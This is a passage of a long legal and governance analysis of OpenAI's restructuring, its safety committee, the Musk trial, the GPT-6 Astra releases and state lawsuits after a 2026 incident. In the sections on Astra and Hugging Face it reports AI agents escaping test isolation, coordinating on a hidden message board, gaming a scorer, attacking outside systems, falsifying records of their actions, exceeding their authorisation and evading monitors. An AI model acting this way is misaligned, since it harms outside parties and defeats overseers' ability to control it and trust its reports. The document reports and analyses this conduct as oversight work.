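The directors can still argue that a delay would harm the mission. They might say the model will help doctors, or that customers will move to a competitor with worse safeguards. They could borrow from OpenAI's letter of May 2025 and argue that a company that falls behind cannot make AGI safe for anyone. This is close to a commercial argument, and a judge might have trouble deciding whether the directors were thinking about humanity or sales. But the committee doesn't have to accept the argument, because it holds the approval right.

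If the company releases the model anyway, it breaches its contract with the foundation. The foundation can ask a court to enforce the contract or replace the company's directors, or do both. If it does neither, Bonta can sue the foundation, which is the party that signed the memorandum, or accuse its directors of breaching their duty to the charity.

The committee's legal position is therefore strong against the company but weaker within the foundation. When the restructuring closed, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Directors who had lost a dispute with the committee at the company could, as the foundation's board, try to narrow its authority or replace its members. They would have to notify the attorney general before narrowing its authority, but the memorandum contains no similar requirement for replacing members, and it names Kolter as chair only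 at the time of the restructuring. As foundation directors, they would owe their loyalty to the mission, so removing members to get a product out would expose them to a lawsuit, but the model might already be on sale by then.

The agreements also do little to protect against the kind of pressure that defeated the board in 2023, when staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Staff are much less likely to revolt over a three-week delay than over the dismissal of a chief executive, but a committee that wanted to stop a major model permanently might face the same threat.

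### If an attorney general thinks an approved model is unsafe

Now suppose that the committee hears about the Welsh problem and approves the release. Lawyers in Bonta's office think this is reckless.

State lawyers may not learn of a model release in time to act. The OpenAI Foundation must give notice of four kinds of corporate change, but not of model releases. The lawyers might hear about the model at a quarterly meeting with senior managers, or call an extra meeting, since managers must be available more often "as needed". The twice-yearly meetings are with the foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee, not the committee that approved the release. California Attorney General Rob Bonta can hire an AI expert, but the foundation has to pay only for reviews of the four listed changes.

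If the lawyers find out in time, they can ask questions and urge OpenAI to wait, but they cannot veto the model. To stop it, they have to persuade a judge that somebody broke the law.

An attorney general could sue the foundation's directors for breach of duty. Not For Private Gain argues that an attorney general can intervene if the committee lets a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. Motive matters because of the business judgment rule. If the minutes show that the committee read the test results, discussed the Welsh problem and concluded that the danger was small, Bonta would probably lose. His case would be much stronger if an email showed that a member voted for release to protect the share price. Not For Private Gain proposes that the attorneys general require the committee to record its reasons in writing when it makes each important decision, which would help them distinguish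 the two cases.

Bonta could also rely on the memorandum. But in paragraph 8 OpenAI promised that the charter would contain the mission-only clause, and it does. OpenAI could argue that it has kept this promise even if a director later ignored the clause. Bonta would answer that OpenAI had promised a rule that worked in practice. No court has ruled on the question.

The attorney general can still use consumer protection and public nuisance law, having waived no rights in the memorandum (paragraph 28). Until a judge intervenes, though, the committee's decision determines which model people use.

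### The critics and the replies

The overlap between the two boards has drawn the most criticism. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had argued that the whole enterprise had operated as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023. The directors who dismissed Altman that month did try to exercise control, but three of the four lost their seats.

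To address the overlap, the states required the committee's chair to stay off the company's board, added a second foundation-only director and required directors who serve on both boards to take annual training in their duties (paragraph 21). The company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers are to provide the training, which may remind directors which role they are in but can't change their interests. Two independent directors can object and demand information, but they cannot outvote the rest. The company's board must also have a majority of independent directors (paragraph 15), but the board itself decides who counts as independent.

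The foundation's power to choose directors also has a limit. The company's charter lets holders of two-thirds of the shares remove directors too, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that investors could remove directors they think care too much about the mission. The foundation owns about 26% of the shares, so if it objected, holders of nearly all the other shares would have to agree.

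The foundation's 26% stake, worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed, may create a conflict of interest. The foundation will receive extra shares if the company's stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards speed. Readers of paragraph 8 do not usually count the charity's own income among the stockholder interests it excludes, although the clause also excludes "any other interest". The foundation also lost a right that no payment replaces. OpenAI no longer reserves AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's licence no longer excludes it.

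Another objection is that nobody has defined "safety and security". The term clearly covers a decision to release a model but may not cover a decision to lobby against a safety bill, and Not For Private Gain regrets that the rule does not explicitly extend to lobbying. The vague wording could help either side, since the committee can claim that a subject affects safety and the company can deny it. OpenAI has published neither the contract that sets out the committee's approval right, which might settle many such arguments, nor the September 2024 board resolution that lists the committee's powers. California is entitled to the contract, so the official who would enforce it can read it, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is complying. San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reports that experts and advocates had similar doubts when the deal came out and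 thought the company could end up in charge in numerous ways.

Critics also noticed that OpenAI had changed the mission statement in its tax filings. The nonprofit had described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", unconstrained by a need to generate financial return. The newer filing omits "safely" and describes the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In Fortune (2026), the nonprofit scholar Alnoor Ebrahim argues that the changes are a sign that profits now matter more to OpenAI than the safety of its products.

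This objection seems to be the weakest. The newer wording matches the purpose already stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation when critics quoted it in April 2025, and paragraph 3 keeps that purpose unchanged. Jennings also interprets the mission as including safe development. Still, the older wording had some meaning. The former for-profit's operating agreement referred to "safe" AGI and put the mission ahead of profit in every decision. The new charter puts the mission first only on safety and security, so a lawyer must now show that a decision concerns safety before relying on the mission's priority.

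Both attorneys general replied to their critics by promising to enforce the terms. Bonta's office had spent a year and a half on its investigation, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), and Bonta said it would keep a close eye on OpenAI. Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Not For Private Gain still thought the restructuring went against OpenAI's charitable mission, but called the result a substantial improvement on the first plan. The states won a great deal compared with the December 2024 proposal, but they accepted that the nonprofit, which had managed the entire business, would lose control in most areas and keep it in one.

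### *Musk v. Altman* and the right to enforce a charity's purpose

Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, wanted a court to undo the restructuring. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) quotes his lawyer, Marc Toberoff, as saying the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct". Paragraph 23 of the memorandum leaves other litigation unaffected, so the memorandum did not stop Musk's lawsuit.

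Musk claimed that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them. A charitable trust here means an enforceable promise to use a gift for a particular charitable purpose. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had donated without conditions, so there was no trust to enforce. Michigan Public (2026) reported that if Musk had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay the foundation up to $150 billion. Musk also wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the for-profit company dismantled.

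The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026, and its outcome depended on when the alleged wrong had happened. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. According to the Daily Journal, he said the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the profit caps. OpenAI answered that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit business in 2019. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to decide the timing question without a jury because the facts were in dispute.

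On 18 May, the jury deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off for the first claim as August 2021. The claim against Microsoft failed along with the charitable trust claim, as Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* (2026) explains. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict. Musk said he would appeal.

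The verdict left open whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, and whether the 2025 restructuring was lawful, but it showed how hard it is for a donor to do an attorney general's job. Musk had also asked California to let him sue as a relator, a private person whom the attorney general authorises to bring a case on the public's behalf. The state refused in April 2025, while it was negotiating with OpenAI.

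Bonta, Jennings and their successors therefore still hold the main power to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose. The foundation can enforce its own contracts with the company, and it owns far more than the 2% of shares a stockholder needs to sue over the balance between profit and mission. California law also allows a charity's directors to sue on its behalf, although OpenAI could argue that Delaware law governs a Delaware nonprofit's internal disputes. Members of the public are the charity's intended beneficiaries, but the memorandum applies only to its signatories. A user harmed by a model would have to bring a separate claim, for example under consumer protection law.

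## OpenAI's safety committee in its first year under those terms

On 12 May 2026, Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), testified in *Musk v. Altman* that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which had delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back. This testimony, which Not For Private Gain quotes from the trial transcript, is the best public evidence of how the committee has used its power over releases.

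It is not publicly known which models the committee delayed, in which year, for how long or why. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the committee received authority in 2024 to delay releases, so either delay could have come before the restructuring.

The lack of pushback is hard to interpret. OpenAI's managers may accept the committee's judgement, or the committee may have asked only for short delays that caused little disruption. Waiting a week for a missing test result is much easier than halting a finished model just before a competitor's launch. As far as outsiders know, the committee has never tried to stop a model that the company's board was determined to release.

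The committee also comes late in the process. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, management accepts or rejects them, and the committee "provides oversight of these decisions". Company leaders brief the committee on the test results, so it depends on them for much of what it knows.

A review before release also comes too late to prevent harm during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was still testing had hacked another company, Hugging Face. The committee's remit includes development, and OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs staff had noticed in the preceding weeks.

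### Part-time directors with no known staff

The Decoder listed four committee members in 2024: Kolter; Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. All four were still directors of the OpenAI Foundation in early September 2026, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. They do this work part-time.

Part-time directors can supervise a complicated business if they have people to check what managers tell them. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to do this checking. The foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and the hires it announced were for grant-making and general operations. By early September it still had no chief executive.

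The foundation can probably get staff if it wants them, since its own board decides how much support the company reasonably owes it. If the committee has no staff, the foundation may never have asked the company for any. The contract for this support is not public. Employees on loan from the company might hesitate to challenge their usual managers, so the committee has reason to want some staff of its own.

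The foundation can afford full-time safety evaluators. Not For Private Gain puts the foundation's stake in the company at close to $200 billion. In March 2026, the foundation pledged to give away at least $1 billion over the following year, mainly for health research and for dealing with AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health. It had given away $7.6 million in 2024, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). A dozen evaluators would cost a tiny fraction of the new budget. The foundation said it would recruit an executive director, but that person would oversee its grants.

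Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated in his trial testimony that the nonprofit had no staff dedicated to AI safety research. He called the company "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

Not For Private Gain considers this description at odds with the restructuring agreements, under which the nonprofit oversees the company's safety decisions. Taylor, the foundation's chair, may simply have been answering the question, which was about research, and the group concedes that the nonprofit was not designed to do safety research. Still, his description of the foundation's work left out its most important power over the company.

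### Directors with business ties to OpenAI

On 21 July 2026, the day it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, to both boards. Both banks are OpenAI customers. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the foundation's ten directors then had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. Altman holds investments in several of OpenAI's partners and suppliers.

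D'Angelo's ties matter most here because he has served on the safety committee. Quora's chatbot service, Poe, is a major OpenAI customer. He also holds shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under the agreements. Cerebras signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring.

These ties create different incentives. A bank that uses OpenAI's models may want the newest one quickly, but it would also suffer if the model leaked customers' data. A shareholder in a chip supplier has a more direct interest in OpenAI's growth. None of this shows that a director voted for an unsafe release. The mission-only rule on safety forbids directors to consider such interests, but outsiders can't check whether they obey it.

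### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline in the agreements, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano as its second director without a seat on the company's board. Christiano researches AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's office for testing AI models.

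According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano also joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. He kept his government post but agreed to recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano estimates a 4% risk that a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities leads to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control over the next year, and a 15% risk over the next three years. He does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He lists slowing development as one thing developers can do about it, and says that outsiders should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

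*OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests it may have been a public relations move, since it came less than two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The overlap between the two boards supports part of this criticism. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. If the committee's other members had not changed since 2024, three of its five members also sat on both.

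But OpenAI went well beyond the minimum in choosing Christiano, since the agreements would have allowed it to appoint another banker. Days earlier, Not For Private Gain had asked for a second independent director with expertise in overseeing the company's safety work, and Christiano fits that description. He can judge technical evidence for himself, which matters more on a committee with no known staff. He still has only one vote, and as an observer on the company's board he receives information but cannot vote there.

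### Two assessments by critics

Not For Private Gain published its assessment in early September, before Christiano's appointment. Its members had opposed the restructuring, but they were careful about what they could and couldn't verify. Of the 20 terms of the agreements they assessed, they found OpenAI compliant with five and presumed it compliant with eight more, mostly because they had seen no sign of a breach. They rated three "potentially noncompliant", one "partially compliant" and one uncertain. The other two had deadlines that had not yet passed.

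The term that lets the committee stop a release was among the five because of Kolter's testimony. The three potential breaches were of the duty to consider only the mission on safety questions, the duty to give the foundation enough resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors.

The evidence that OpenAI put money ahead of its mission is the series of security incidents in 2026, above all the Hugging Face attack. In late June, staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it was not required. In early July the agents crashed an internal server, and the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. These facts suggest bad judgement, but they don't show whether money was the motive, since a careful company with no shareholders could have made the same mistakes. To prove a breach, an attorney general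 would need records of why the directors or managers acted as they did.

The argument that the committee lacks resources has a similar weakness, since it rests on there being no public sign that the committee has staff. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the company meets the independence requirement under a narrow definition. Not For Private Gain argues that directors' business ties could still affect their judgement when the mission and the company's financial interests diverge.

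*OpenAI Report Card*, published in October, is harsher. It appears to be the work of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of Californian civic groups, because it describes the coalition's May letter to Bonta as its own. According to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the letter asked him to revisit the deal, commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI went public, and review whether the foundation's governance protected it from conflicts of interest.

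The report card concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. On safety, it criticises OpenAI for dissolving four teams since it removed safety from its mission statement. But it describes the closures as happening over roughly two years, which does not fit that timing because the restructuring was only one year old. The more recent closure of the Preparedness team, just before the Hugging Face attack, is better evidence for its case.

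OpenAI does not appear to have answered either assessment point by point, but its other statements respond to some of the criticisms. The foundation presented Christiano as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and said its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". It also credited the two attorneys general with strengthening that governance.

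Not For Private Gain had also complained that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was out of date. The framework calls for a review at least once a year, but OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025, so it did not mention the committee's power under the agreements to require safeguards or stop a release. OpenAI had meanwhile filed a weaker framework under California law. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

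### The release of GPT-6 Astra

The outdated framework soon mattered, because on 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk from such a model, even during development. But Not For Private Gain points out that the framework did not specify those safeguards, because OpenAI had planned to update it before any model reached this level. OpenAI had not published the update when it gave Astra that rating, so the committee had no detailed published standard for judging the release.

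OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it improved the safeguards, then judged the remaining risk low enough to proceed. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and monitoring systems were meant to catch what the model did not refuse. The announcement does not include a minimum refusal rate for release.

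OpenAI also simulated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. But when OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that models like Astra could sometimes evade its monitoring when testers told them to. A safety committee would have had to weigh this evidence, but neither announcement mentions the committee.

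### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found two main problems. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them.

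Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes relied on external tools when this was unsafe. Part of the difficulty was that OpenAI wanted the model to be less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on hard tasks, but a more persistent model may also carry on when it should stop and ask for permission.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said publicly that the model OpenAI shelved "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. News reports attribute the decision to shelve it to OpenAI without naming the person or body responsible. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Rai, Mint and Ray, 2026) mentions no role for the safety committee in the decision.

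Under the 2025 framework, management would have made the decision on the advice of the internal safety group. The committee may still have influenced the outcome. Kolter had described causing delays by asking for more data, and such a request might never be reported. Christiano had joined less than three weeks earlier, but nothing in these accounts connects him with the decision either.

The decision had a commercial cost. OpenAI gave up an October launch on the eve of its annual developer conference, and no regulator or court is known to have ordered it to. But the company had reasons to be cautious that had little to do with its governance. The Hugging Face attack had damaged its reputation, and another unreleased model had got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September. Releasing a model that its own tests had found deceptive would have been risky for the business as well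 as the public. The case is good evidence that OpenAI's internal tests can stop a release, but much weaker evidence that the committee can stop one that managers want.

OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes the system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a model. According to the card, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, it does not show how much OpenAI had improved on GPT-6.1. Somebody at OpenAI decided that the remaining fault was acceptable, but it is unclear whether the committee had a say.

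### The annual report on the mission

OpenAI's first annual report on its mission was apparently due by about late October 2026, a year after the restructuring. The company had not published one by early September, and it is unclear whether it has since. No such report describing the safety committee's work has come to light.

Even a report published on time might contain little about the committee, because the duty is to report on the mission, and OpenAI could fill many pages with medical research and grants. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to explain when and how the committee used its powers, what staff and money the committee has, how the company told it about security incidents, and whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Not For Private Gain also wants OpenAI to publish the wording that defines the committee's approval right.

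In its charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with similar values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. Not For Private Gain also asks whether OpenAI still intends to do this and how it would decide when to do so.

### What a share listing would change

In November 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* reported that OpenAI had postponed its public listing to 2027 and was raising private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

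A public listing would not by itself end the foundation's control, because the agreements' rules on approval and notice would still apply. Not For Private Gain still calls on OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's special stock and the committee's contract would both survive a listing.

However, the foundation's stake shrinks whenever the company issues new shares to others, which makes it easier for investors to reach the two-thirds needed to remove a director. When the foundation held its original 26%, investors needed about 90% of the remaining shares to remove a director against its wishes. Not For Private Gain estimates that a funding round in March 2026 may have reduced the stake to 22.3%, which would lower the share investors need to about 86%. If the stake fell to 15%, they would need about 78%. The foundation would still choose the replacement for any director removed.

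A listing would also let far more shareholders sue over the balance between profit and the mission. Before a listing, the threshold is 2% of the stock, or $25 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Afterward, $2 million of stock would be enough. An investor who sued over a delayed release would probably have a weak case because of the mission-only rule. A wealthy critic of OpenAI could buy enough shares to sue over a release that came too soon.

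A listing might also help outsiders, because US securities rules require companies that go public to describe their governance and file their material contracts. If the committee's contract with the company counts as material, the public might finally be able to read it.

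## The Hugging Face attack and the states' lawsuits against OpenAI, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to do a long task without a person approving each step. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, so its rules for deciding when a model is safe to release were little help. The state attorneys general needed another way to influence how the company tests its models, and by November California had asked a judge to order changes.

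### Missed warnings

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products, so that it could measure what the models were capable of, and relied on an isolated environment to keep the agents off the internet. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August describes several occasions when staff could have realised that the isolation was failing:

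- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents. The team also saw agents on the internet when they were not allowed there.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and the message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after an internal server had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline and blocked the flaws it had found.
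- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.

Agents reached the internet again the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face a day later, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It linked the agents to the break-in on 20 July, after agents had set off another alarm by attacking OpenAI's own systems, and told the public on 21 July. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) counts OpenAI's week of ignorance among the most stunning revelations of the affair.

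OpenAI had most of the information it needed. One team saw the message board in May, and responders came across it in June. But OpenAI acknowledges that in early July the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents either did not know about the board or did not grasp its importance. It says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also concluded that the safeguards it uses in its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

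The agents also did a lot of damage inside OpenAI. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and on 25 July stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible.

OpenAI let three outsiders, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible, and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, but joined in to help the group. In about 7% of the transcripts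 the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, on a small scale.

The investigators, two from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. The investigators' brief did not include the incidents during training in May, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack. They studied what the agents did, so the public has mainly OpenAI's own account of the decisions that matter most to a state's lawyers, such as letting the June run continue and resuming tests in July.

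### Letters and subpoenas

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to Sam Altman on 3 August. They asked OpenAI to "immediately cease and desist" from tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it showed that it could run them "in a controlled and responsible way". They did not say what would count as controlled or who would decide.

In their letter, the attorneys general wrote only that OpenAI "may have violated" consumer protection and data privacy laws, and they would have needed a judge to enforce a halt. OpenAI had already blocked ExploitGym by then. The attorneys general also wanted a say in when such tests could restart, but OpenAI kept that decision for itself. Their demand that OpenAI preserve records had more force, because courts can punish a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit. They listed eleven categories of records,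 including any concerns that staff had raised about test safeguards.

In late August, Alabama issued a subpoena, which OpenAI was legally required to answer, unlike the letter. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) describes an inquiry into whether the company broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) defines OpenAI to include the OpenAI Foundation and its board members, so Alabama could ask for the records of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which might show what the committee knew about the warnings.

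California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation at the beginning of September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. He served a subpoena on 30 September and announced it the next day (Grande, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*, 2026). In the announcement, he said that developers have a legal responsibility to make sure their models do not carry out cyberattacks, during testing as well as after release.

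Baker (2026) reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware had also served a subpoena. Both states that had negotiated OpenAI's restructuring were now investigating the company, about a year after agreeing not to object to the restructuring.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the two claims. The first, under the Unfair Competition Law, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops and tests models, and that it allowed its agents to enter other people's systems without permission. The second alleges that its unsafe training and testing are a public nuisance. The suit also names 100 unidentified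 defendants, a common way to leave room for adding people or companies later.

Bonta's allegations go well beyond the events of one week in July. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these were successful attacks. By the time he sued, OpenAI had made only 27 incidents public, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Some involved the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and Australian government websites. In another, on 20 September, an agent escaped its test environment and reached an outside chatbot, even though OpenAI had already tightened its security. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for two more hours until staff intervened.

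The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has cooperated. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times, according to Detrow and Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026). Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving the September subpoena. He may have decided he would learn more through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant records and make witnesses available.

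Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged nuisance, return money it gained unfairly and give up profits from the misconduct. The order would also require monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). In September 2025, by contrast, Bonta wanted OpenAI to decide how to make ChatGPT safer, saying "We leave it to them for the how" in The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025).

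He is also asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000, which is trivial for a company that investors value at more than a trillion dollars. If the judge instead counted one violation for each Californian who saw a misleading statement, and ten million did, each defendant could owe up to $25 billion. The penalties are hard to predict because judges have a lot of discretion over how to count violations. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost it far more than $400,000 in delays alone.

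California has a lot to lose if it drives AI companies away. It attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of the national total, and half of the state's share was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, which is some evidence against critics who thought California would go easy on OpenAI after the restructuring.

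### What the 2025 memorandum adds

Bonta does not have to prove that OpenAI broke the 2025 memorandum of understanding, because neither of California's claims is for breach of it. He could still use the memorandum as evidence of what the company had promised.

This probably makes his case easier. He would need evidence of motive to show that OpenAI had broken the mission-only rule on safety, but in a nuisance case he has to show that the testing was unreasonably dangerous, whatever the motive. The memorandum also contains no rules for testing, so a judge enforcing it might conclude that OpenAI had followed the right procedure and still tested its models badly.

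A ruling under general law would also matter to Google, Anthropic and Meta, which did not sign the memorandum but are subject to California's nuisance and consumer laws. If a judge held that testing a hacking model without adequate monitoring is a nuisance, these companies' lawyers would have to take the ruling into account.

The lawsuit may, however, do little to clarify or strengthen the agreements. The judge may never have to decide how far the committee's approval right extends, or whether staff should have told the committee about the alert in June. But discovery might give Bonta the evidence of motive that a claim under the memorandum requires, such as an email showing that a manager resumed the tests to protect a launch date.

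Suing the foundation is also awkward for Bonta, because he supervises it as a charity on behalf of the public and any penalty it paid would come out of its charitable assets. But with the foundation as a defendant, a judge who wanted OpenAI to test more safely could give orders to the people who control the company as well as to the company.

### Has California singled out OpenAI?

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In the full statement carried by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he added that the company would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards.

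He is right that other companies have had similar incidents. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during testing, as Axios reported. But this is a weak legal defence, because an attorney general does not have to sue every offender at once, and a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 negligence case, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, even though most other owners did not carry them either.

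The conduct of OpenAI's staff also weakens this defence. OpenAI could fairly reply that nobody knows how to prevent models from sometimes misbehaving, but Bonta also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI's report shows that responders knew about the message board on 27 June and left the run going, and that testing resumed two days after they discovered that the agents controlled a server. OpenAI would need to show that its competitors also carried on after similar warnings, and even that might only prove that they should be defendants too.

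Pusateri's argument is stronger as an objection to the remedy. If a judge makes OpenAI spend three extra weeks on containment before each test, competitors that change nothing gain three weeks, and the public is still exposed to their mistakes. A statute could bind all the companies at once. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the whole industry, but such inquiries can take years, and in the meantime a state can sue only the companies it has evidence against.

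### Does public nuisance law fit?

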